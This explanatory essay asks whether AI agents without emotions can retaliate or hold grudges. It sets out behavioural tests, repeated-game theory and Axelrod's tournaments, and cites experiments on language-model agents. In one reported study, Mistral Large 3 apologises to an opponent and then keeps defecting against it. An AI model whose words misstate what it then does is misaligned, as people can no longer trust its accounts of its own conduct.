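# Can retaliation and grudges emerge in AI agents that have no social emotions?

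## What retaliation, revenge and a grudge are, and how to tell them apart in behaviour

Retaliation is harming an agent, or withholding a benefit from it, because of something it did earlier. People who retaliate are usually angry. Anger, like resentment and guilt, is a social emotion, which is an evolved feeling about another agent that motivates action. AI agents have no such evolutionary history. Whether they can still punish, retaliate and hold past wrongs against others depends on both what they can do and what those words mean.

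The standard setting for studying it is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. The usual payoffs to a player are these:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 (R, the reward) | 0 (S, the sucker's payoff) |
| **Defect** | 5 (T, the temptation) | 1 (P, the punishment) |

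Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects), but two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. In a repeated game, the same players face this choice many times and can make each move depend on earlier ones. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a player puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. Getting 3 in every round forever is then worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ), which is 30 when δ is 0.9.

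A program a few lines long can play grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects forever. A woman who cooperates for twenty rounds, is cheated by her partner in the twenty-first, and then angrily refuses ever to cooperate again would leave the same record of play. But her moves are caused by anger and the program's by one stored bit that has flipped from 0 to 1, so the two would act differently in situations the game never presents. The woman might also pay to have her partner's winnings cut, or refuse to sit next to him at lunch.

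### Defining the terms

"Retaliation" covers both players because the word doesn't specify a motive. Punishment, or a sanction, is a loss that a victim or third party imposes on an agent for an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) adds that the punisher must intend the hardship, so what a prisoner's family suffers as a side effect is not part of the punishment. In biology, Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, prefer a definition on which the punisher accepts a temporary loss to lower a cheat's payoff and gains later because the cheat cooperates more. Grim trigger does not punish by that definition, because defecting doesn't reduce a player's own payoff in the round in which it happens. The wider sense of punishment is more useful where motive is in dispute, because it does not require a later benefit.

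Instrumental punishment is punishment that an agent carries out for its expected effect on later behaviour. Revenge is harming a perceived wrongdoer as an end in itself, even if the harm achieves nothing else. It is one form of spite, which Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* as an intrinsic motivation, at least under some conditions, to frustrate other agents' preferences. A grudge is a lasting change in how one agent treats another because of a past wrong, and it persists even when the present situation gives no reason for it. A grudge may involve only avoidance, such as declining someone's invitations for decades.

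Many people would say that revenge also needs a feeling. The philosopher Robert Nozick included one in 1981 when he listed five differences between revenge and retribution, which *Why Retributivism Needs Consequentialism* (2014) quotes in full. He wrote that revenge has a particular emotional tone, "pleasure in the suffering of another", whereas retribution may have no emotional tone at all. The other four differences are that revenge is personal, may answer a slight rather than a wrong, need not have an internal limit, and need not involve any general principle about similar cases. Retribution does have an internal limit, and the person who exacts it accepts some such principle.

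If Nozick is right, an agent that feels nothing cannot take revenge, however long it pursues a wrongdoer and whatever it gives up to do so. This follows from the meaning of "revenge", so no experiment could test it. We would still want to know whether the agent would accept a loss to hurt someone who had wronged it.

The definition also fits some human cases poorly. Rosebury (2009), in *Private Revenge and its Relation to Punishment*, imagines a parent who kills her child's murderer because his continued existence is intolerable to her. She takes no pleasure in the killing and doesn't care what he feels, yet it is surely revenge. Rosebury's own definition doesn't require pleasure but still requires resentment, so it too rules out an unfeeling avenger from the start. He also finds that philosophers have never agreed on what revenge means. Charles Barton holds that it logically requires a judgement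 of moral wrong, while Suzanne Uniacke uses a separate word, "vengeance", for retaliation that involves such a judgement.

Because usage is so unsettled, a definition by behaviour and motive is legitimate, and it leaves open whether AI agents without social emotions can meet it. Under this definition, an agent harms someone "as an end in itself" if it would still choose the harm when it could expect no benefit from it. This requires only the sense of aiming that people ordinarily use when they say a chess program aims at checkmate, though someone who thinks that nothing without feelings can have ends will not accept it.

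### Evolutionary function and immediate cause

The biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished between the proximate and ultimate causes of an animal's behaviour. As *The Exercise–Affect–Adherence Pathway* summarises him, proximate causes are the biological or psychological mechanisms that immediately control the behaviour, and ultimate causes concern its functional significance in evolution. *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* applies the distinction to punishment: people punish because of an intuition they call a sense of justice, not because they calculate that punishment works in the long run.

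Both answers can be true. Revenge may exist because it benefited those inclined to it, even though the avenger seeks no benefit. Wiegman, in *Payback without Bookkeeping*, contrasts payback with proactive aggression, such as assault to commit robbery, and points out that the contrast concerns the agent's motive and leaves open what that motive evolved to do. Even specialists confuse motive with evolved function. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* describes one school of economists who agree that evolutionary explanations don't identify motives, but then ascribe a selfish motive to animals that trade favours.

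The same mistake can be made about training as about natural selection. Suppose that training rewards an agent whenever its sanctions get a cheat to cooperate again. That explains why the agent punishes, but not whether it predicts the effect of each sanction, and would drop the sanction if the prediction changed, or whether a defection now triggers the sanction directly. "It retaliates only because retaliation worked" is true in both cases, and with evolution in place of training it may be true of the angry woman. Grim trigger is a third case, because it predicts nothing and aims at nothing, and any purpose its rule serves is the programmer's. So an agent's lack of feelings does not show that its retaliation is instrumental.

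### Where artificial agents keep the past

A reinforcement learner is a program that learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step it receives a description of its situation, called the state, picks an action and receives a reward. Over time it shifts towards actions that bring more reward in total. The simplest version, Q-learning, keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each the discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After every step it moves the relevant estimate a little towards r + δ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Larger systems replace the table with a neural network. Information about past rounds can be stored in the state, if the designer includes, say, both players' last moves; in a network's internal memory, if it has one; and in the estimates, since the estimates for cooperation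 fall when partners defect. A table learner that sees only the last round cannot distinguish a partner who defected ten rounds ago from one who never did, so its lowered estimates would apply equally to every partner.

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text from a large body of human writing, and that developers then train further to follow instructions and complete tasks. In a language-model agent, a surrounding program gives the model a text describing the situation, the model writes a reply, and the program carries out the move or software command in that reply. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, ordinarily stay fixed while the agent is in use, so a betrayal in round six of a game does not change them. To respond to the betrayal later, the model needs a record of it in the text it receives. According to *The Effect of State Representation on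 LLM Agent Behavior* (2025), an agent in a repeated game needs a natural-language account of earlier play in every round.

Designers supply that account in different ways. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026), one prompt lists the choice, reward and penalty of each past round of a gambling task, and another has the model rewrite a stored note to itself based on the last three rounds. Designers also choose how long the record is. In one run in *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama-4-Scout had the previous 80 rounds in its context at round 121. Whoever controls the text can remove a wrong from the record or add one that never happened. The weights carry something different, the regularities of human writing, a good deal of which is about anger and getting even.

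### Four tests

An agent's motive cannot be seen in its moves alone, so testing for one means changing the situation and seeing whether the retaliation changes too.

An agent that punishes only to influence others should stop when it will never meet the target again and nobody will learn of the punishment. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) reports a test of this in people. In the experiment, 111 men each played 54 one-off games in which a trustee received money and sent back 0, 25 or 50 per cent of it. The participant could then spend up to 5 Swiss francs to cut the trustee's payoff, by two centimes for every centime spent. In the "hidden" games, the trustee was never told of the cut and could not work it out from the final sum. Participants still punished trustees more for sending back nothing than for sending back a fair share, and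 they did so, less strongly, when the victim was somebody else. They punished less when a computer had set the amount sent back, so a dislike of unequal payoffs or general ill will cannot fully explain the punishment. They punished more often and more heavily when the trustee would find out, which suggests that they also cared about deterrence. Yet they rated retribution as a motive at only 1.75 on a five-point scale, and their ratings did not correlate with how they had punished, which is a reason for caution about the explanations that language models give for their own behaviour.

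Punishment that persists in this test does not depend on any benefit the agent could expect in that game, but it may still have originated as a deterrent. Raihani and Bshary allow that people punish in such experiments because their psychology evolved where encounters were usually observed and repeated. *When Punishment Pays* argues that an emotional disposition that is beneficial on average will also operate in the occasional case where it is not. A machine trained only on repeated games could likewise carry the habit into a single game and, like grim trigger, have no wish to harm. It might also disbelieve the assurance that nobody is watching. The opposite result is easier to interpret. If an agent punishes when it is observed but stops when punishment can have no effect, it was very probably punishing for the effect.

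People buy less punishment as its price rises, even when they have nothing to gain from punishing, so sensitivity to price does not separate calculation from passion. In *Do Non-strategic Sanctions Obey the Law of Demand?*, Anderson and Putterman (2003) had 216 participants play five rounds of an investment game in groups of three, with no two people meeting more than once. After each round, participants could pay to reduce the others' earnings, at a randomly varied price per dollar of reduction. They bought more than $3 of reductions for each other group member when it was free, $1.95 at 5 cents, $0.49 at 60 cents, and $0.38 at $1.20, when punishing cost more than it took away. Demand fell with price, much as it would for ordinary goods. Sensitivity to price therefore shows that an agent weighs the harm against other things it values, but not why it values the harm. If price makes no difference,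 the likelier explanations are a fixed rule or an extremely strong motive. The prisoner's dilemma alone cannot test this, because a player gives up nothing by defecting. Wiegman observes that this is why tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, needs no spiteful motive. To test for price sensitivity, the experimenter has to add a way of paying to do harm.

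Instrumental punishment should end once the offender reforms or makes amends, because there is nothing left to correct. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents set quantities, and the experimenters suddenly raised one agent's quantity to 5.625. The other, a language-model agent, responded with 5.0, slightly more than its own profit in that round justified. When the experimenters lowered the offender's quantity to 2.5, the language-model agent immediately returned to a cooperative 3.75. This looks like correction, though a tit-for-tat rule would do much the same without having any aim.

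The amends test can mislead in both directions. A purely calculating player might choose grim trigger, which never relents, because an unforgiving threat deters better. Vengeful people, meanwhile, can be satisfied by compensation. *Retributive Sentiments Track Both Deterrent and Compensatory Concerns* reports experiments with 74 Mentawai horticulturalists in Indonesia and 600 Americans, who wanted victims repaid with the same kind of thing they had lost, plus a penalty that was higher for repeated and for intentional offences. The test directly measures the condition under which retaliation ends. It also has to be based on an agent's moves, because its words may not match them. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model Mistral Large 3 apologised after an opponent had exploited it and then kept defecting even when the opponent cooperated.

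The closest thing to a direct test for a grudge is to keep the present situation the same and change only the past. In *LUDOBENCH*, Jain and Kumar (2026) gave six language models identical positions in Ludo, a dice race game in which players capture each other's pieces, once with a neutral history and once with a story of earlier conflict. The story measurably changed the models' moves, which Jain and Kumar interpret as sensitivity to the prompt. Ufeoshi and colleagues similarly paired the same current outcome with different invented outcomes for the previous round in one condition.

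An agent that acts differently after being wronged may hold a grudge, or it may be using the wrong as evidence of what the offender will do next. A player who captured your piece last time may be more likely to do it again, and guarding against that is prudence. To isolate a grudge, the experimenter has to make the old wrong useless for predicting the offender's behaviour, for instance by having the offender cooperate for a hundred rounds afterwards or by giving it no further moves. Tests of language models also need a control story that is equally long and vivid but irrelevant, since almost any added text can shift a model's choices. An agent that acts the same whether or not it was wronged may be forgiving, or may have no record of the wrong.

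## What the theory of repeated games proves about punishment

An agent that cares only about its own payoffs can have good reason to retaliate. Game theorists have proved this for players who meet repeatedly, remember earlier rounds and calculate what serves them best. The proofs don't assume that players feel anger or any other social emotion, or that they wish to hurt anyone.

The central result is the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone published it. Roughly, if the same players will keep meeting and care enough about the future, threats of punishment can sustain almost any pattern of play in which each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

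### The folk theorem

The formal version needs some vocabulary. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player would gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. A player's average payoff is its discounted total multiplied by (1 − δ), which puts the repeated game on the same scale as a single round, so that getting 3 in every round is an average of 3. A combination of average payoffs is feasible if the players could produce it by some mixture of the outcomes of the one-round game. Player i's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it makes its best reply to what they do:

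minmaxᵢ = min (over the others' actions) of max (over i's own actions) of i's payoff.

According to the theorem, for any feasible combination of payoffs (v₁, …, vₙ) that gives every player more than its minmax payoff, there is a threshold below 1 such that, whenever the players' patience δ exceeds it, the repeated game has an equilibrium in which each player i averages vᵢ. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, call it obvious that equilibrium payoffs must be feasible and give every player at least its minmax payoff, but surprisingly little else is needed.

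In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the minmax payoff is 1, because a player whose partner always defects can still get 1 by defecting too. The feasible combinations of average payoffs form a four-sided figure with corners at (3, 3), (5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 5). So the theorem covers both steady cooperation, which gives each player 3, and some very lopsided arrangements. Suppose that in two rounds of every five Ann and Ben both cooperate, and in the other three Ann cooperates while Ben defects. Ann averages 1.2 and Ben 4.2. If they are patient enough, this is an equilibrium, because if Ann ever refuses to be exploited, both of them defect from then on and she gets 1 per round. Punishment here enforces whatever pattern the players are following, fair or unfair, and a "wrong" is just a departure from that pattern.

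*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives the short proof. The players take the actions that produce the chosen payoffs. If one of them deviates, the others hold that player to its minmax payoff forever. The deviating player gains once, by at most a fixed amount, but loses in every later round. The discounted total of those losses grows without limit as the discount factor δ approaches 1, so it exceeds the gain if the player is patient enough.

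### How patient the players must be

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used a simpler punishment. After any departure, the players play an equilibrium of the one-round game in every later round. This threat can sustain any feasible payoffs that are better for everyone than that equilibrium. It sustains less than the minmax threat in games where the one-round equilibrium pays more than the minmax, but in the prisoner's dilemma both payoffs are 1, so the players lose nothing by using the simpler punishment.

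Reverting to mutual defection is what two grim-trigger players do, with one small amendment to the rule: a player must also defect after its own defection, and not only after the other's. Someone who keeps cooperating with such a partner gets 3/(1 − δ) in total. Someone who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 1/2. At δ = 0.9 the comparison is 30 against 14. Below 1/2, no threat of any kind can keep both players cooperating in every round, since no punishment holds a defector below 1. (Taking turns to exploit each other, for an average of about 2.5, is easier to sustain and needs only δ ≥ 1/4, because the player whose turn it is to lose could gain only 1 by refusing.) A chance that the game will end works in the same way as impatience, so a player who puts full weight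 on the future but expects another round with probability 0.9 also has a δ of 0.9.

Tit-for-tat requires more patience because it punishes less. Against a tit-for-tat partner, a player can defect once for 5, accept 0 in the next round while the partner retaliates, and then return to mutual cooperation. From the third round on, its payoffs are the same as if it had never defected. The defection is unprofitable when 3 + 3δ ≥ 5 + 0, or δ ≥ 2/3. Defecting every other round gives the same threshold.

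### Whether the victim would carry out the threat

All of this concerns successful threats, which nobody has to carry out. The retaliation is off the path of play, meaning that the strategies prescribe it for situations that do not arise while everyone follows them. A Nash equilibrium does not require such moves to be in the player's interest, so a player could threaten something ruinous to itself, and the equilibrium would hold as long as the threat deterred everyone.

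Game theorists therefore usually require a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which remains a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that only a mistake or a defection could produce. A threat is credible in this sense if the player who made it would still want to carry it out when the time came.

Tit-for-tat fails because a calculating player who is patient enough would forgive a defection rather than retaliate. Let δ be 0.9, and suppose that one of two tit-for-tat players has just defected for some reason and will now go back to copying. If the victim retaliates, it gets 5 while the other cooperates. In the next round each copies the other's last move, so the victim gets 0, and they go on alternating. The victim's total is 5/(1 − δ²), about 26.3. If it cooperates instead, both return to cooperation immediately and it gets 30. Forgiving is better whenever δ is above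 2/3, the same threshold above which the threat of retaliation deters defection. Tit-for-tat performs even worse after a round in which both have defected. It keeps both defecting, for a total of 10 each, while a player who cooperated from then on would get 0 once and 3 in every later round, for a total of 27.

An agent that retaliates after a single defection, even though it knows its partner is playing tit-for-tat, gives up about 3.7 in payoff. A fixed rule or a wish to retaliate explains this better than calculation does.

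Grim trigger passes the test, at least for players who decide separately. Once both are going to defect forever, a player who cooperated alone would get 0 in that round instead of 1, so each defects because the other will. The permanent hostility is not a grudge as defined earlier, because the present situation gives both players a reason for it.

In other games, holding an offender to its minmax payoff can reduce the punisher's payoff more than the offender's, so the punisher needs an incentive to carry it out. Aumann and Shapley, and separately Rubinstein, solved this problem for players who do not discount the future. As Fudenberg and Maskin describe their construction, the other players punish an offender just long enough to cancel its gain. They also punish anyone who fails to do its share of the punishing, anyone who fails to punish that player, and so on without end.

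Discounting can break that chain. Fudenberg and Maskin give a game in which a player who holds an offender to 0 gets −2 in every round of the punishment. The player will accept this only if refusing would bring a longer punishment. Whoever carries out that longer punishment must in turn be threatened with one longer still, and each further level requires more patience than the last. With δ below 1, this eventually becomes impossible, because a punishment in the distant future hardly matters now, however long it lasts.

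Fudenberg and Maskin's own solution for two players is to have both punish each other at once. After any departure from the plan, each plays its minmax action against the other for a set number of rounds, and then they resume the original plan. If either departs during the punishment, the count starts again. The punishment is long enough to deter the first departure but short enough that the whole sequence, bad rounds followed by good ones, is still worth more than the minmax payoff. A player who refuses to take part can get no more than its minmax payoff in that round and then has to restart the sequence, so refusal only postpones the good rounds. Fudenberg and Maskin used this strategy to prove the folk theorem for subgame-perfect equilibria in every two-player game.

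The theorem can fail with three or more players. In one counterexample, three players each choose one of two options, and all of them get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, but then they get 0 as well. They cannot be compensated later without rewarding the offender equally, because all three always receive the same payoff. No subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game gives the players an average payoff below 1/4, although their minmax payoff is 0.

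Fudenberg and Maskin add the condition that the set of feasible payoffs above the minmax must have as many dimensions as there are players, so that one player's payoff can be raised or lowered a little without moving the others' in step. This makes it possible to reward punishers. The players hold the offender to its minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, then move permanently to a pattern of play in which everyone except the offender gets a small bonus. A punisher who shirks loses its bonus and becomes the next target. Punishing may lower a player's payoff for a while, but the bonus is permanent, so patient players gain more from it than they lose by punishing. They punish out of self-interest and don't have to care what the offender did or to whom.

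### Abreu's penal codes

*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) showed that players can sustain a system of threats, counter-threats and rewards without a long memory. With n players, n + 1 paths of play are enough: the one the players intend to follow, and one punishment path for each player. Whenever player i departs from the current path, play switches to the start of i's punishment path, whether i cheated on the original plan, resisted its own punishment or failed to punish someone else. The size of the offence doesn't matter either, since under discounting there is, as Abreu puts it, no need to "make the punishment fit the crime." The threats are credible because the punishment paths are themselves equilibria, and a player who spares an offender is punished in turn. The harshest possible code gives each offender the worst subgame-perfect equilibrium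 that exists for that player.

In the prisoner's dilemma, permanent mutual defection is already the worst equilibrium for both players, so Abreu's harshest code adds nothing to grim trigger. But a milder code of the same form fixes the fault in tit-for-tat. After a defection, the offender must cooperate for one round while the victim defects, and then both cooperate again. Any player who departs from this becomes the offender in the next round. With δ = 0.9, the victim gets 5 and then 3 forever, a discounted total of 32, so it would rather punish than forgive. The offender gets 0 and then 3 forever, a total of 27. If it defected during the punishment instead, it would get 1 and then face the same punishment a round later, for a total of 25.3, so it does better to submit.

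The table gives the totals under each rule when δ is 0.9. A player who never defects gets 30.

| Rule both players follow | The most a player can get by defecting | Victim's total if it punishes | Victim's total if it forgives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 29.3 | 26.3 | 30 |
| Grim trigger | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| One round of submission | 29.3 | 32 | 27.3 |

Players who feel nothing and want only points would follow the last rule exactly, though an onlooker might describe it in moral terms, as an offence followed by penance and reconciliation.

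### The temptation to let bygones be bygones

Subgame perfection rules out threats that one player would abandon alone, but two players who can talk might agree to abandon a threat together. After a defection between grim-trigger players at δ = 0.9, carrying out the punishment is worth 10 to each player, while returning to cooperation is worth 30. The offender could suggest that they forget the defection and cooperate, and the victim would gain by agreeing. But if the offender foresees this, the threat no longer deters defection, because defecting once and being forgiven is worth 5 + 27 = 32, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout.

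Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, are skeptical of equilibria in which punishment hurts the punisher as well as the offender. They find it inconsistent to claim that a credible threat of mutual defection sustains cooperation, because players who believe they can sustain cooperation are unlikely to give it up after one of them cheats once. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if there is no history after which both players would rather switch to the play it prescribes after some other history.

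Grim trigger fails this requirement, but cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can still meet it. In Farrell and Maskin's remedy, the offender cooperates while the victim defects, as in the one-round rule above. At 32, the victim does better than if they simply resumed cooperation, so it has no reason to agree to a pardon. No such remedy exists in some other games. In a version of stone-scissors-paper in which both players get nothing when they choose the same object, only the payoffs of the one-round equilibrium meet the requirement. Two firms that compete by undercutting each other's prices can share the full monopoly profit only if each receives at least about 32 per cent of it.

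Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, proved that despite these limits, almost every finite two-player game has an efficient, weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium if the players are patient enough. Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found an error in the proof of Farrell and Maskin's main theorem and supplied a corrected proof. Their sufficient conditions still hold.

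Motive would also change how a victim responds to renegotiation. A calculating victim accepts an offer to forget a defection and resume cooperation, while a vengeful one may refuse. An offender who expects a refusal is less likely to defect.

### Punishment when nobody has done wrong

The results so far assume that each player sees exactly what the other did. If observation is imperfect, players will sometimes punish a partner who cooperated. When two grim-trigger players each misread 1 per cent of the other's cooperative moves as defections, their cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average and never returns. Between two tit-for-tat players, one misreading starts the alternating exchange described above. In evolutionary models, generous tit-for-tat reduces this problem by letting some defections go unpunished.

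Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled a cartel of calculating firms, each of which has agreed to produce less than it would like in order to keep the price high. No firm can see how much the others produce. They all see the market price, but a low price may mean either that a firm overproduced or that demand fell. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all go back to the larger quantities of the one-round equilibrium for a fixed number of periods, then return to the cartel quantities.

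Producing a little more raises a firm's profit today, but it also raises the probability that the price will fall below the trigger and start a price war. In equilibrium the extra profit equals the expected loss from the added risk, so no firm overproduces. Every firm can work this out about the others, so when the price does fall below the trigger, they all know that demand was low and that nobody cheated, but they still start the price war.

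The threat of a price war deters cheating only if the firms carry it out even when they believe no one has cheated. If they excused a low price whenever they believed everyone was innocent, they would always excuse it, and cheating would be profitable. During the war, each firm is producing its most profitable quantity given what the others are producing, so no firm can gain by leaving early on its own.

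In Green and Porter's numerical example, prices come out weekly, the price in a normal week has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling below the trigger, and a price war lasts ten weeks. Normal conduct then continues for 40 weeks on average, so a price war breaks out about once a year. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s, which Green and Porter offer as a plausible real case.

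Economists had usually taken such price wars as a sign that a cartel was falling apart or that its members were driving off a newcomer. In this model, the price wars hold the cartel together. They are not retaliation in the strict sense, since no firm is responding to anything another firm did. A sudden spell of hostility between two agents therefore need not mean that either of them feels wronged or believes it was wronged.

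### Fighting for a reputation

The folk theorem requires a game without a known last round. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) examined a game that has one. A chain store has a branch in each of several towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market or start a ruinous price war. The payoffs below follow the form used for this game in Kreps and Wilson's (1982) *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, but the numbers are illustrative.

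| | Rival | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | 0 | 2 |
| The rival enters and the chain gives way | ½ | 0 |
| The rival enters and the chain fights | −½ | −1 |

The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is that every rival enters and the chain never fights, even though it seems sensible for the chain to fight the first few entrants so that the rest stay away. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will give way, and the last rival will enter whatever has happened before. In the town before that, fighting would lower the chain's payoff by 1 and change nothing later, so it gives way there too. The same argument applies to each earlier town back to the first. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, note the odd consequence that even if the chain had fought every entrant so far, the next one should still confidently expect it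 to give way.

Selten found this disagreement between plausible behaviour and game-theoretic reasoning disturbing, and suggested that explaining what people do required a theory of limited rationality. Kreps and Wilson found that a little uncertainty was enough to explain it. Suppose the rivals think there is a small probability p that the chain is "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting an entrant to giving way. (The firm's costs may make fighting profitable, or it may enjoy being tough.) A strong chain always fights. A weak chain, which has the payoffs in the table, reveals that it is weak the first time it yields, and every later rival then enters. So a weak chain with many towns ahead of it also fights, because fighting costs it 1 now and yielding would cost it much more later.

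With these payoffs, a rival stays out if p is greater than (½)ⁿ, where n is the number of towns left, including its own. If p is 1/10, rivals stay out while four or more towns remain, because 1/10 is more than 1/16. If p is 1/1,000, they stay out whenever more than ten remain. Rivals stay out because they know the chain would fight, so it almost never has to.

Near the end, the weak chain starts choosing at random whether to fight. With p at 1/10 and three towns left, the rival enters, and a weak chain fights with probability 1/3. The overall probability of a fight is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4, so entering is worth 0.6 × ½ − 0.4 × ½ = 0.1 to the rival, slightly more than staying out. If the chain fights, the next rival raises its estimate of the probability that the chain is strong from 0.1 to 0.1/0.4, or 1/4, so a weak chain improves its reputation by acting as a strong one would.

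Milgrom and Roberts reached similar results with rivals who suspect that the chain may follow a simple rule, such as always fighting or never fighting. As that suspicion shrinks towards zero, so does the probability that the chain fights, but the deterrent effect remains. They mention the "fighting ships" that ocean shipping lines used in the early twentieth century to undercut newcomers, though they add that it is hard to tell whether the aim was to frighten off others. Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that the effect can arise even when every rival knows that the chain is weak, as long as the rivals aren't sure that the others know it.

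If both sides have a reputation to defend, they can end up in a long fight. Kreps and Wilson consider a chain store that faces the same rival over and over, where neither knows whether the other likes to fight. Both may keep fighting at a loss in every round, each hoping the other will give in first, which would look like a feud from outside.

The same idea makes cooperation possible in a prisoner's dilemma of fixed length. The teaching notes *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (1993) summarise a model by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson in which a few players can only play tit-for-tat and many others pretend to be one of them. The real tit-for-tat players have little direct influence, but they matter because others imitate them.

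In these models, you can't tell an agent's motive from its moves while enough encounters lie ahead, because an agent that calculates deliberately copies one that enjoys fighting. Their moves differ in the last town, where the strong chain, which enjoys fighting, fights and the weak one, which calculates, always gives way.

### Limits of the theory

The folk theorem establishes that punishing equilibria exist, along with a great many others, and does not select among them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting in every round is an equilibrium at any δ, and Ann's arrangement with Ben is also an equilibrium if the players are patient enough. Suspicions about the other player's type do not narrow the choice much either. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that varying the kind of irrationality players suspect can produce, in a long finite game, essentially every payoff that the infinite game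 allows, even if the probability of that irrationality is arbitrarily small.

The theorem also does not describe how players would reach any of these equilibria. Farrell and Maskin remark that even assuming players reach an equilibrium seems to presuppose some prior negotiation. Two programs that start with random moves and adjust to their rewards have not negotiated, so experiments with reinforcement learners are needed to find out whether they come to punish each other.

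The horizon also has to be long enough. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round and no doubt about the other player's payoffs, the only equilibrium is to defect throughout, for the same reason that the chain store never fights. Games with several one-round equilibria are an exception, because players can punish earlier conduct by playing a worse equilibrium at the end. An experimenter who tells two agents that they will play exactly ten rounds removes the standard reason for a calculating player to retaliate, although agents that doubt each other's rationality may still have a reason to do so.

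When players see every move and the threat of punishment deters them from defecting, nobody has to carry out the threat. Two grim-trigger players cooperate in every round, and so do two players who would forgive any defection. An observer can't tell the two pairs apart until someone defects or an experimenter forces a defection. An agent that learns from its own experience also gets no reward or correction for a threat it never carries out, which affects how training can shape a disposition to punish.

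## When evolution favours agents that retaliate at a cost

The folk theorem allows many equilibria, and evolutionary models add a process that selects among them. These models describe a population of strategies, which are fixed rules for playing a game. Strategies that score well leave more copies in the next generation, and mutation occasionally introduces a new one. The strategies have no feelings or foresight, so if retaliators take over, it is because they outscored the alternatives.

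### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit computer programs to play it. Each of the 14 entries, plus a program that chose at random, played 200 rounds against every program, including a copy of itself, for the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two programs that always cooperated would get 600 points each, and two that always defected would get 200. Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat, the shortest entry, won with an average of 504 points per game.

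Axelrod ranked the programs in his tournament by total points, and tit-for-tat won by getting other programs to cooperate. It defects only after its opponent has, so it can never outscore that opponent, and the score table in Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, shows no wins for it in individual pairings. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for never defecting first, and they earned about 600 points in their games with one another.

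Two of those eight never forgave. James Friedman, whose 1971 proof used permanent reversion to mutual defection, entered grim trigger, and Morton Davis entered a program that cooperated for ten rounds and then played grim trigger. They came seventh and eighth. The table shows that the lack of forgiveness hurt against Leslie Downing's program, which tried to learn how its opponent responded but opened with two defections. Tit-for-tat punished them, went back to cooperating and got 597 points from the pairing, while grim trigger got 207. But forgiveness achieved nothing against the random program, where grim trigger got 598 points and tit-for-tat got 441.

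Axelrod published these results and held a second tournament, with 62 entries from six countries and games of unannounced length. Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat again and won again. Friedman's grim trigger came 52nd, partly because it scored badly against a program called Tester. Tester defected in the first round and, if its opponent retaliated, cooperated and then played tit-for-tat for the rest of the game. In a game of average length, 151 rounds, tit-for-tat scored 0 against Tester, then 5, then 3 in each of the remaining 149 rounds, for a total of 452. Grim trigger kept defecting after Tester cooperated, so it scored 0, 5, 5 and then 1 in each of the remaining 148 rounds, for a total of 158.

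Strategies that forgave too readily also did badly. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row, would have won the first tournament if someone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, but it came 24th because programs like Tester could defect every other round without triggering retaliation.

These results depend partly on which programs compete and under what rules. Amnon Rapoport and two co-authors divided the first tournament's programs into three groups of five in every possible way and sent each group's winner to a final. Tit-for-tat won only 11 per cent of these tournaments, while a program that Rapoport had co-written in 1979 won 25 per cent. Nice programs still won nearly all of them, so the reanalysis counts against tit-for-tat more than against its general approach.

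In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the tournament's surviving code and repeated the event 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the repetitions. When they added 209 newer strategies, tit-for-tat dropped to 57th of 272 and Friedman's grim trigger came 83rd. Computer-trained strategies took seven of the top eight places.

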